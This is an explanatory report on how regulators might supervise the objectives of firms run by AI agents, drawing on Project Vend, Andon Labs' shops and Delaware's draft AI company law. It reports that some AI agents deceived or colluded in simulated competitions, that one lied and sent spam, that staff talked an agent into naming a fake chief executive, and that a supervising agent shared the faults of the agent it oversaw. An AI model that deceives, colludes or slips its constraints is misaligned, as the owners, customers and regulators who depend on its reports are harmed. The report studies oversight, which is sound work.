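# Can a regulator supervise the objectives of a large AI-run firm?

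## What an AI-run firm is and where its instructions are found

In an AI-run firm, AI agents make most of the business decisions and carry them out without a human approving each one. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools to reach a goal someone has given it. It can look for suppliers, send email, move money and give tasks to other agents. No large company is known to operate this way. A few very small businesses come close, and one government has proposed a legal form for companies with no human managers.

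Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, writes that most regulators assume they can identify who makes a company's decisions, hold those people to account, and enforce the rules within a known jurisdiction. Firms run by AI agents put all three assumptions in doubt. To learn an ordinary firm's objectives, an inspector can read the board minutes and question the managers. In an AI-run firm, the inspector has to establish what objectives the owners gave the system, and then whether it pursues those and no others. The evidence is in software, text and the numbers inside an AI model, and it may be split among several companies.

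### How close real firms come

In 2025 Anthropic, working with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, which staff named Claudius, found products, set prices and dealt with customers, and at first it lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely ended the loss-making weeks. People still stacked the shelves and had to save the agents from bad deals. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were once about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance when an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

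Andon Labs then set up a real shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna's only parameters were to spend less than that and turn a profit, SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported. Luna chose the name, the stock and the interior and hired two people, though humans signed the lease and helped with permits. Five months later, the $100,000 was down to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays reporting by SFGate and IEEE Spectrum, quotes a clerk who felt he was more or less running the place himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

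The shop's first dismissal shows more clearly who decides. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs stepped in, had Luna search its memory for the policy, and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so on the definition above this was not a decision by an AI-run firm.

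Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reserve the term "full autonomy" for AI that makes decisions and puts them into effect without human approval. They warn that people who are supposed to approve an AI's suggestions may end up rubber-stamping them. A regulator deciding whether a firm is AI-run would therefore have to look at how often people reject the AI's suggestions, since showing a human approver on an organisation chart proves little.

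In another trial, Andon Labs has AI models invent and run their own online businesses. The ones shown in *Make Me a Million-Bench* had between zero and four sales each, and all of them were also losing money. But AI-run businesses have been improving. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report, says that leading models were running the office vending machine at a profit by late 2025. It adds that the shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm lost money at first because of rent and wages, but did better with each new generation of models. Fortune (2026) reports that at these businesses a lead agent directs sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics, and that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed the applicants by phone and made the offers.

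In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform on which it runs these businesses, to outside operators through a waiting list. The founders say they run their own shops to monitor every interaction and learn from the failures, but an outside operator who wants only the income has less reason to watch so closely.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced in the Financial Times that his government was planning a new kind of company that AI would own and operate, with low taxes, its own rules of governance and no regulation. It could have human shareholders but would not need any. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that companies need humans to run them so that there is someone to jail for a company's crimes. Milei answered that states do not jail companies; they fine them, seize their assets and dissolve them, and could do the same to an AI company. A columnist in the Indian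 newspaper Mint, who recounts the exchange, sides with Harari, arguing that a fine deters because people with a stake in the firm feel it, which an AI would not.

I think that last step goes too fast.

A system that actually pursues profit will avoid conduct that risks a fine whenever the expected fine outweighs the gain, even if the system feels nothing. But the fine deters it only because of that goal. A system that pursues market share, for example, might pay the fine and carry on, so the regulator needs to know the goal before it can know whether its fines deter. Milei's answer also assumes that regulators watch the company and intervene, which is hard to reconcile with a company that operates without regulation.

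### Who sets the goal and who chooses the means

In today's systems, a human decides what the business is for. According to Reed and colleagues, agents differ from the chatbots they grew out of in that the user sets a goal and the agent works out the means, changing them as new information comes in. The agent can also use other AIs and software tools as assistants, and it acts directly on the outside world by entering into transactions and making payments. Reed and colleagues call the power to set the goal "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, and the power to choose the means "solution autonomy", which the user grants to the agent. Andon Labs kept goal autonomy when it told Luna to make a profit, but it left Luna to choose whether to do so with candles or bicycles.

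An owner can therefore disclose every decision that humans made and still be unable to tell the regulator what the firm will do next. Reed and colleagues list some ways solution autonomy can go wrong: the agent may recruit untrustworthy sub-agents, put the user's aims above customers' interests, or escape constraints that keep it from reaching its goal.

The distinction is less clear in an actual firm than in theory. When many agents work together, most get their goals from other agents. In Project Vend, for example, the chief executive agent set sales targets for Claudius. Training can also leave a model with aims that no user chose. A regulator can use goal autonomy to identify who has the authority to set a goal, which helps in assigning responsibility, but other aims may also influence what the system does.

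Those other aims often come from other companies. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain that starts with the developer, which creates and trains the model. A deployer adapts the model for a particular use, and the user puts it to work. The recipient experiences the result but has no part in producing it. (Confusingly, the European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer".) No one in the chain has all the information, because developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, and users know their own business but may not know about faults that arose earlier in the chain. At Andon Market, Anthropic is the developer, Andon Labs is both deployer and user, and someone buying a soda is a recipient. If a client runs a business on Pion, the client becomes the user, and a regulator then has three companies to ask.

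### Where the aims reside

An AI-run firm's aims are found in six places: the model's training, the developer's standing rules, the owner's top-level goal, the agents' constraints and permissions, the performance measures, and the instructions agents write for one another.

Training is the hardest to inspect. A developer trains a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs score well. This can produce learned objectives, which are aims the model tends to pursue because of its training, whether or not anyone wrote them down. In one mild example, Claudius had the task of making money but kept granting discounts to staff who asked for them. Anthropic suspects that training the agents to be helpful led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice", but even as the developer, it had to infer this aim from their behaviour.

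A programmed rule is a line of code that anyone with the file can find, read and delete. A learned objective, such as one about discounts, comes from training and has no such line in the model's weights, so a developer who dislikes it has to train and test the model again. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that simulated competitions between agents revealed collusion and deception by Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards. Anthropic took these findings into account when it trained Opus 4.8, which deceived less. A firm can therefore acquire different learned objectives by switching to a new version of its model, without changing its own instructions. It can also have an undisclosed objective, meaning an aim that guides the system but does not appear in what the firm told the regulator, even if nobody at the firm has lied. Only tests of the system itself could reveal such an aim.

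Developers also write standing rules for the model that apply across all their customers, covering what it should refuse and whose instructions prevail in a conflict. Anthropic publishes such a document for Claude, called a constitution, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. Developers put these rules into effect largely through training, so the text is evidence of what the developer intended, but the trained model may follow it well or badly. A developer can also add rules that it does not publish.

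The owner's top-level goal, the aim set for the system as a whole, is usually short. Willison, in *Project Vend*, reproduces part of Claudius's original prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts work: "Your task is to generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how the start-up gave its agent a small phone-app business, $350 and one sentence of instruction: "Grow this business as much as possible, now." In 24 hours the agent brought in no new revenue and, by the company's account, lied and sent spam. The owner writes this goal and can quickly give it to a regulator, but the regulator would learn little from it about lying or spam.

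A constraint is a written or coded limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of its goal. Claudius's prompt included a written one, a warning not to order far more stock than the machine could hold, which works only as far as the model complies. Anthropic also gave Claudius no access to a payment interface, so it always had to check with a human before buying. Nobody could persuade Claudius to bypass that limit, because the software gave it no way to pay, so the word "programmed" does fit here. The same limit keeps Project Vend just short of being an AI-run firm. Owners and deployers control the constraints and permissions and can normally see them.

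Performance measures can act as instructions because agents work towards them. Owners choose the measures at the top of a firm, and lead agents may choose the ones below. In Anthropic's shop, the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, could set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week. Anthropic added Seymour Cash partly to stop the giveaways, and discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A regulator who saw only the discount figures would have concluded that the shop had become strict.

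The instructions that agents write for one another are the least settled. Seymour Cash's messages to Claudius included a ban on pricing below a 50% margin. Luna similarly wrote and stored an attendance policy, but failed to apply it. The agents control these instructions, though outsiders can sometimes influence them. During a vote on what to call the chief executive agent, Anthropic employees persuaded Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had won, and Claudius announced him as the actual head of the business. The project's overseers later took back control. Owners can read such messages if someone keeps them in a log, the stored record of what the agents received, decided and did, but they may have little reason to. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian report on the launch of Pion, the owner can intervene at any level but need only set a general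 direction, and gets updates through one supervising agent without dealing with the others.

### An invented firm to calculate with

The real shops are too small to show what supervision would cost, so this report uses an invented company, called the example firm. It is a grocery distributor whose owners have given it the top-level goal of maximising long-run profit within the law. It holds $100 million of capital, a thousand times what Andon Labs gave Luna, and its 10,000 agents use a model from an outside developer. They make one million decisions a day, an average of 100 per agent and between 11 and 12 per second around the clock. The table shows what each place might contain; every entry in the second column is invented.

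| Where the aim resides | Example firm (invented) | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A tendency to agree with whoever is asking | Developer | Nobody directly; the developer can study the weights, others can test the model's behaviour |
| Standing rules | Do not deceive customers | Developer | Anyone, for the published part |
| Top-level goal | Maximise long-run profit within the law | Owners | Owners, and a deployer that hosts the system |
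| Constraints and permissions | A spending limit for each buying agent | Owners and deployer | Owners and deployer |
| Performance measures | Margin, spoiled stock, late deliveries | Owners, then lead agents | Owners, if they look |
| Instructions between agents | "Stop ordering from this dairy" | Agents | Anyone with access to the logs |

Without legal powers, a regulator can read the firm's published standing rules and little else. Even with those powers, it faces three separate questions: whether it can know the firm's instructions, whether it can predict the firm's conduct from them, and whether it can act in time.

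A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Newspapers printed Luna's instructions within days of the opening, but nobody could have worked out from them that Luna would write an attendance policy and then lose track of it. Claudius's prompt didn't mention the onion contract either, but the contract did no harm because a person who knew the law saw the exchange and objected before the deal went through. If reading and replying to such a message takes one minute, the example firm makes about 700 more decisions in that time.

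## Deciding what to supervise: instructions, conduct or results

A regulator can't follow a million decisions a day, so it has to choose which part of the firm to supervise. It can approve the firm's objectives before the firm opens, require the firm to run its own risk controls, forbid particular conduct, or set results that the firm has to achieve. Ordinary grocers are already subject to the last three kinds of supervision. Food companies must plan for contamination, must not sell recalled goods, and must keep the bacteria in their products within set limits. Approving objectives would be new, since company law in many countries lets a business pursue any lawful aim.

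The options differ in what the regulator has to know beforehand and how late it learns of a harm. The table applies each option to the example firm, using invented rules.

| Option | Rule for the example firm (invented) | What the regulator must know | When a harm comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve objectives | The top-level goal must include obeying the law | Which goals lead to acceptable conduct | Before opening, if the goal itself is bad; otherwise when someone outside complains |
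| Require risk controls | The firm must list the ways its food could make people ill and monitor each one | Whether the plan is adequate and whether the firm follows it | When the firm's own monitoring catches it, or at the next audit |
| Forbid conduct | No agent may ship a recalled batch | Which acts cause harm and how to recognise them | At the act, or before it if software blocks the shipment |
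| Set results | Salmonella may appear in no more than a fixed share of samples | How to measure the harm and how much of it to accept | After the harm, at the next measurement |

Delay does more harm at an AI-run firm than at an ordinary one. If the example firm reports its results once a month, it makes about 30 million decisions between reports. An agent that discovers a profitable way to relabel old stock could pass it to every warehouse well before the next report.

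### Approving the objectives

Much of company law deals with managers who put their own interests ahead of the shareholders'. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, ask what the law should do once software replaces the managers. In their account, an algorithm pursues its goal "precisely and thoroughly", so the problem shifts from keeping managers loyal to choosing the goal. They expect legal debate to centre on goal-setting, first for subsidiaries with one narrow job and later for whole companies.

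German law tells a company's management board to act in the company's best interests, which leaves the board wide discretion. If software ran the company, someone would have to specify how much the share price counts, over what period, and which aim gives way when two conflict. Armour and Eidenmüller ask whether anyone would want such a company to operate a nuclear power plant if its main goal were a short-term rise in its share price.

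Their remedy is a "corridor" of permissible objectives. Founders would declare at registration that the firm's goal lies inside the corridor, and the state would wind up any firm that left it. They would not let the registrar admit only the firms it considers socially acceptable, because that would deter risky but worthwhile investment and invite arbitrary decisions. Because an algorithm with a permissible goal can still break the law, they also propose strict liability, under which the firm pays for the damage even if no one was careless. Compulsory insurance would back this liability, though they also consider making shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings instead.

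Armour and Eidenmüller doubt that countries will agree on any of this. A company with no human managers can place its headquarters wherever it registers, so a state can export lax rules. Milei's plan for unregulated AI companies fits that prediction.

A more basic weakness of the corridor is that it would have to be wide. "Maximise long-run profit within the law" would pass, and so would the stated goal of almost any business. Narrowing the corridor means deciding what companies are for. Bruner (2020), in *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation*, argues that policy on these technologies has to rest on a view of corporate purpose that comes from outside the technology. Legislatures have long argued about that purpose, and a regulator who has to approve the example firm next month cannot wait for them to settle it.

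Agents built on language models also behave little like precise optimisers, as Claudius's discounts showed. The top-level goal is only one of the six places where an AI-run firm's aims are found. Even a complete set of instructions is a poor guide to conduct, so approving the top-level goal gives a regulator little assurance about how the firm will behave.

The sentence stating the firm's goal is still worth having on file. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national register for the most advanced AI models, in which developers would disclose what they have built and what they know of its risks without having to meet any standard. A register of AI-run firms could work the same way: the state would record each firm's goal without judging it. If the example firm later turned out to be pursuing market share at a loss, the regulator would only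 have to prove that the firm had made a false declaration, which would be much easier than proving that market share is a bad thing to pursue.

### Making the firm control its own risks

Rules that forbid conduct or prescribe results require the regulator to know the right actions or outcomes in advance. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that regulators usually lack this knowledge about AI. For example, if a regulator bans the use of race as an input to a model, the model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and the ban may stop developers from using the data they need to detect this. AI also has too many uses, and changes too fast, for one set of fixed rules to cover it.

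One proposed alternative is management-based regulation, which already governs toxic pollution, food safety and chemical plants. The regulator requires each firm to write a plan, follow it and keep it up to date. For AI, the plan would document what the system is used for, what its goals are and how it could fail or cause harm. The firm would then carry out its precautions, check whether they work and correct them, and regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. The firm has to identify the dangers itself, and it knows its own operations better than any official.

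Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that this can work. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required companies to plan for pollution prevention, and foodborne illness fell after regulators required juice producers to plan for food safety. Both results are encouraging for a grocery distributor. But outsiders could measure the pollution and count the illnesses, so a firm with a worthless plan risked exposure. They would have no similar way to detect many of the harms from an AI-run firm.

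Firms can also produce plans they don't follow, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge. AI makes this easier, because the example firm's agents could write a careful 400-page risk assessment in minutes, whereas a human company that submits one has at least paid people to think about risk for some weeks. An auditor would learn more by sending the firm a false recall notice and timing how long it takes to hold the goods than by reading the assessment.

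A more serious difficulty is that an AI-run firm may have no managers. The leash in Coglianese and Crum's title protects people because someone holds it, and they insist that the firm's managers and engineers keep hold of it. If an AI-run firm appoints an agent to control risk, that agent will probably use the same model as the agents it supervises and share their faults, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's leniency.

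Having a human monitor the system does not solve the problem either. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not classify her. The human in the car, who was there to take over in such cases, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. That seems right, and the review would have helped because it did not depend on anyone paying attention during those few seconds.

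Management-based rules therefore suit an AI-run firm only if the regulator also specifies who outside the system is accountable for the plan. Coglianese and Crum distinguish a firm with harmful goals from a firm whose goals are fine but whose AI has learned the wrong ones, and from an AI that defies both its owners and the regulator. Reviewing a firm's top-level goal for approval can expose only the first problem. A plan that requires the owners to check what their agents do has some chance of catching the other two.

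### How much control a complex firm requires

One argument against all of these options is that a regulator simpler than the firm cannot control it. The argument draws on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Its central result is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out and named in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

Suppose that any of 1,024 equally likely disturbances can hit a system. Identifying which one occurred takes ten yes-or-no answers, or 10 bits of information, because 2^10 = 1,024. The regulator has 16 possible responses, or 4 bits. Ashby's law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can therefore bring at most one disturbance to a given outcome, and all 16 responses together can bring at most 16. However well the regulator chooses its responses,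 at least 1,024 / 16 = 64 different outcomes remain, which is 6 bits of variation.

The general form of the law is H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R), where O is the outcome, D is the disturbance, R is the response, and H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify something. Once the response is known, the condition means the disturbance can be worked out from the outcome, so the two are equally uncertain. Learning the response removes at most H(R) bits of uncertainty about the disturbance, so at least H(D) − H(R) bits remain. The outcome is therefore at least that uncertain when the response is known, and it cannot be less uncertain when the response is unknown.

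An inspectorate with a few dozen possible orders seems to have no hope of holding every outcome steady at the example firm, whose agents meet countless different situations.

But regulators want to prevent a few harms, not hold every outcome steady. They do not care, for example, whether the firm stocks Gouda or Edam. When outcomes are counted only by whether those harms occur, Ashby's condition fails. Suppose 16 of the 1,024 disturbances would put contaminated food on sale, and stopping the shipment always prevents this. There are now two outcomes, harm and no harm, and the regulator needs only two responses, stop and allow, to prevent harm while the firm goes on trading. In the general formula, if up to k disturbances can lead to the same outcome under one response, the minimum falls by a further log₂ k bits. Stopping the shipment leads to "no harm" for all 1,024 disturbances, so the minimum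 falls by 10 bits and disappears.

The saving in working hours is also large. Suppose one in 10,000 of the example firm's million daily decisions involves a recalled product. At one minute each, checking those 100 decisions would take one person less than two hours a day, while checking all the firm's decisions would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts.

Something still has to pick the 100 out of the million, and Ashby's law does not measure how hard that is. Recalled food is easy to find because ordinary software can match the batch numbers on a recall notice. Price-fixing is much harder to find because, if the agents of two distributors settle into keeping prices high, each price may look normal and the harm lies in the pattern. So a short list of harms makes the regulator's job manageable only if each harm has a sign that someone can recognise.

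Ashby and Roger Conant published a related theorem in 1970 in a paper whose title has become a slogan, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Taken literally, the title would mean that the state had to build a working copy of the firm's AI before supervising it.

Conant and Ashby proved something much narrower. They called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, that is, if it minimizes the outcome's entropy. They showed that, among the regulators that achieve this, the simplest always give the same response to the same state of the system. They called that fixed link between states and responses a "model". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that this is far from what most people mean by the word. An inspector who stops every recalled batch and passes everything else meets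 the definition, even if she has no idea how the firm's agents think. A regulator can also count as good when the outcome is predictable but terrible, such as a distributor poisoning every customer.

Wentworth then proved a result closer to the slogan. In his version, the regulator has to decide what to record about the system before it learns which problem it will face. If the possible problems are varied enough, it has to keep everything it has observed that bears on the system's state. A regulator with a settled list of harms can therefore work with little information, but one that expects to add to the list should keep far more than it currently uses. For an AI-run firm, this is a reason to combine a short list of rules with a very full log.

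### Simple rules, and firms that work around them

Some regulators go further and argue that complicated firms need simple rules. Their best-known case comes from banking. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) point out that a dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant. Bank rules, by contrast, had grown more complicated. The first Basel accord, the international agreement on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses, ran to 30 pages in 1988. The second had 347 pages and the third 616, and a large bank's calculations could involve millions of estimated numbers.

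Banks have to estimate all these numbers from short histories, and a formula that fits the past closely may have fitted chance events. To test this, Haldane and Madouros took about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis, and compared two measures from before the crisis. The risk-weighted ratio divides a bank's capital by its assets, counting safer assets for less, and the weights often come from the bank's own models. The leverage ratio weights all assets equally. Risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived, but leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average at the banks that failed.

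Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio was a better predictor than the leverage ratio. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may be simple enough for a detailed formula to work, or that the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because American banks already had to meet a minimum ratio and had responded by buying riskier assets.

They also tried predicting failures among these banks from small random samples. When fitted to 100 banks, a model that used five indicators did worse than any one of those indicators alone, and even worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity, the share of a bank's assets held in cash and similar forms.

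This is a strong argument against any elaborate score for the objectives of AI-run firms, because regulators would have no large AI-run firms to fit it to.

It is a weaker argument for relying on one simple limit. The leverage ratio did best where most banks had no reason to manage it, and if the second explanation is right, it did worse once they had. Haldane and Madouros accept that danger and suggest giving the two ratios more equal standing. Noss and Murphy (2017) reply in *The Dog and the Boomerang*, on the Bank of England's staff blog, that some financial risks behave in complicated ways that complex rules sometimes capture better. De Gregorio (2012), commenting on the speech, favoured simpler rules but noted that nobody had clearly explained why the international ones became so complex. One likely reason is that banks kept finding ways around the simple version, and agents that search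 constantly for easier ways to reach a goal would find them faster.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) shows that banks in Germany systematically underreported risk when the second Basel accord allowed them to set their capital requirements with their own risk models. The study used records of individual loans. Banks adopted the models in stages, which allowed a comparison between loans under the models and loans still under the standard weights. Underreporting was greater among banks that gained more from it.

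In a 2014 version of the study, Behn and colleagues estimated that actual default rates exceeded the models' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. On 10,000 loans, that means 50 to 100 more defaults than the banks had told the regulator to expect. Loans made under the models defaulted more often, yet banks held less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier.

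Behn and colleagues concluded in 2014 that simpler rules might work better. Their evidence fits a more specific lesson at least as well, which is that a firm should not supply the figure that decides how strictly the regulator treats it. Even a simple rule would have failed if it relied on the firm's own estimate, and a complicated one might have worked with outside data. The interest rates suggest that a regulator can compare what a firm reports with what it does when its own money is at stake. If the example firm's risk plan called a supplier safe while its buying agents demanded a discount for expected spoilage, one of the two would be wrong, and the regulator should check the plan first.

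### What to supervise at the example firm

For the example firm, the regulator should start with a short list of forbidden acts and required results, and check each using information the firm does not produce. It can match shipments against public recall notices, buy food from shops and test it for bacteria, and compare the firm's prices with wholesale costs and other distributors' prices. These checks do not require the regulator to understand the agents, and they still work if the firm changes its model. If software can recognise a forbidden act, such as shipping a recalled batch, the firm should have to block it before the goods leave, because a monthly figure would arrive too late.

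A short list will miss things, so the firm should also have to keep a risk plan. Coglianese and Crum assume a firm has managers; here, a named person responsible for the plan and an auditor the firm cannot dismiss would take their place. The plan should never reduce the firm's other obligations, or the firm will have the same reason to understate its risks that the German banks had.

The owners should declare the top-level goal and the main constraints, and report any change to them. The regulator should refuse only a goal that is unlawful on its face. It needs the declaration to judge whether a fine would deter the firm, and to hold the firm to its stated goal if its conduct suggests another. Approving the goal in any stronger sense would take a lot of argument and would tell the regulator little about what the firm will decide next week. It could also let the owners answer any complaint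 by saying that the state had approved the firm's goal.

This arrangement is weakest against harms that nobody thought to list and that leave little trace outside the firm. The example firm's agents might gradually stop buying from small dairies that complain about late payment. No shopper would fall ill, prices would hardly move, and each dairy would see only its own lost contract. The pattern would show up in the messages between agents, but the regulator could find it only if it had the right to read them.

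## Obtaining the firm's instructions: filings, inspection powers and secrecy

Delaware has drafted a law that would give officials the right to read messages like the ones about the dairies. The state has an outsized influence on American company law. In 2022 it was the legal home of 68% of the Fortune 500, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the Canadian law firm Fasken.

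The 2 June 2026 text of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which has one owner, whom the draft calls the member, and an AI agent as its manager. An AIC could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state waives some of its rules for approved firms while officials monitor them. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each firm would have to finish its test within 24 months. An AIC could test its business only with other organisations, so the example firm could supply shops but not sell to shoppers or buy milk from a farmer who trades in her own name.

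### What the owner has to write down

To form an AIC, the owner files a certificate of formation, which becomes a public record. It contains names and addresses, a declaration that an AI agent runs the business, and a statement of purpose, and the draft forbids anything else.

The statement of purpose is a "reasonably detailed description of the nature, purpose, and scope of the business". An owner could mention the top-level goal there, but a description of the trade would probably be enough. The AIC has no powers beyond those in its statement, and a court can dissolve it for exceeding them. The owner normally isn't liable for the firm's debts, but she becomes liable if she knew or should have known that the firm was doing business outside the statement. She could therefore be liable if the example firm's agents started lending money to shops, but not if they put pressure on small dairies,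 because that is still part of the grocery trade.

The owner can rewrite the statement at any time by filing an amendment. But officials can suspend a firm that goes beyond its approved application, so an amendment alone would not let the example firm become a lender.

The operating agreement, the contract that governs the owner's relations with the company, comes closer to describing the agent. It must summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The owner may change all three without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct, so a vaguer summary leaves the owner freer to change the agent. For example, "A system of agents built on a large language model, able to order, price and pay for groceries" would still be correct after the firm switched to a different model, even one more likely to deceive. The top-level goal is arguably not part of the agent's structure,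 abilities or training, so the owner could change it from profit to market share without changing the summary. Even an amended agreement can stay in the firm's own files, because the draft doesn't require anyone to file it.

The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals". None of the documents it prescribes has to state them.

| Document | What the draft requires in it | Who receives it | What the example firm might write (invented) |
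|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of formation | Names, addresses, statement of purpose | Secretary of State, as a public record | "Buying groceries from producers and delivering them to shops" |
| Operating agreement | Summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training | Nobody, unless officials ask | "A system of agents built on a large language model" |
| Sandbox application | Risks, test plan, shutdown plan, capital, exemptions wanted | The sandbox committee, in confidence | "Main risk to the public: spoiled food" |
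| Records of actions | A signed record of each action the manager takes | Nobody, unless officials ask | "Ordered 400 crates of milk" |

### What officials can ask for

The application form must cover ten items, including the applicant's legal history, the benefits and risks of the business, how it will protect data, which laws it wants to be exempt from, and how it would stop the agent in an emergency. The agent's instructions are not on the list, but the list is a minimum, and both the committee and its administrator may ask for anything else. The committee must also decide whether the applicant has "an adequate understanding of the innovation" and a good enough plan to monitor it and shut it down. An official could fairly argue that judging this requires seeing the agent's instructions. An applicant who refused to provide them would have little recourse, since the committee's decisions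 cannot be appealed.

Time is a bigger obstacle. The administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone she chooses, has 10 business days from the filing to check the application, request missing information, consult every state agency concerned and make a recommendation. The committee must decide within 30 calendar days of the filing. It can extend that deadline once by up to 30 days, or agree with the applicant on an extension of up to 60. The draft does not pause these deadlines while the applicant answers questions. Many of the example firm's instructions would not exist yet anyway, because agents write them for one another once the business is running.

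The committee has ten voting seats. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission hold four. Two go to lawyers, two to people with experience in developing or implementing AI, and two to people the Secretary chooses. Admitting a firm takes six votes, so the committee could admit one without the votes of the two members chosen for their AI experience.

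Officials get much more once the firm is operating. The draft's most useful power comes from its definition of a record, which is easy to overlook and extends to any data an AI agent takes in or produces. This covers prompts, which are inputs, and messages such as those from a lead agent to a buying agent, which are outputs of one and inputs to the other. The owner must keep these records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, and swears in the application to make them available for audit on request. The records cover four of the six places where a firm's aims are found: the top-level goal, the constraints, the performance measures and the instructions between agents.

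The manager must also document every action in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. At a million decisions a day, the example firm could produce about 730 million signed records in a 24-month test. The draft doesn't specify what a record has to contain, so "Ordered 400 crates of milk" might be enough, even though it leaves out the instruction that led to the order. The whole firm must keep records, but the duty to make one for each action falls on the manager. If the owner named only the lead agent as manager, the other 9,999 agents might not have to sign anything.

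An official also has to know what to request. If she waits for a complaint, she may never see the messages about the dairies. She would do better to make a standing request for, say, every instruction to an agent to stop using a supplier.

### The safeguards that are not in the text

Fasken's account of the draft describes a stronger system, in which each AIC would need limits on its authority encoded into its AI before deployment. The AI would have to check each activity against those limits before going ahead and would keep a detailed log. If this were the law, officials would receive the firm's constraints in a form that software could test.

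The June text requires the records but includes neither the encoded limits nor the check beforehand. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, describes both as features of a product from Norm Ai, a company that builds AI for legal compliance. Delaware's Secretary of State engaged Norm Ai to help design the AIC. Under Norm Ai's approach, "legal engineers" encode a company's limits of authority into the agent before deployment, a supervisory AI checks every action against them in real time, and attorneys review the important transactions.

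That last feature also appears in descriptions of the bill. State representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee responsible for the draft, told reporters that an attorney would review the agents' logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The June text doesn't require this either. A later draft may have added these safeguards, or people may be describing Norm Ai's product as though the bill required it. A regulator can enforce a statutory duty against every AIC, but without one it can't make a firm that bought a cheaper product provide the same safeguards.

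The Innovation Attorney points out that even in the vendor's version, if the supervisory AI silently fails and lets a forbidden contract through, the contract would probably still bind the company, because the other side could not have known about the limit.

### The dispute over the draft

The project began with a joint resolution that Governor Matt Meyer signed in July 2025 (Delaware News, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). A year later, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued for the resulting proposal in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay is the founder of Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee. They argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says, and that a ban would push them offshore, beyond the reach of any court. In their view, giving the agents a legal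 form makes their conduct visible and creates an entity that can be sued.

Critics see the idea mainly as a shield for owners. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a solution in search of a problem" in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Christopher Bruner, cited earlier on corporate purpose, told WHYY that the state had no overall plan for the fallout from AI-run companies. Frank Burns, a Delaware legislator, expects the protection to encourage riskier models. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thinks the likely result is an "overly generous liability shield", in remarks from the Financial Times quoted in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

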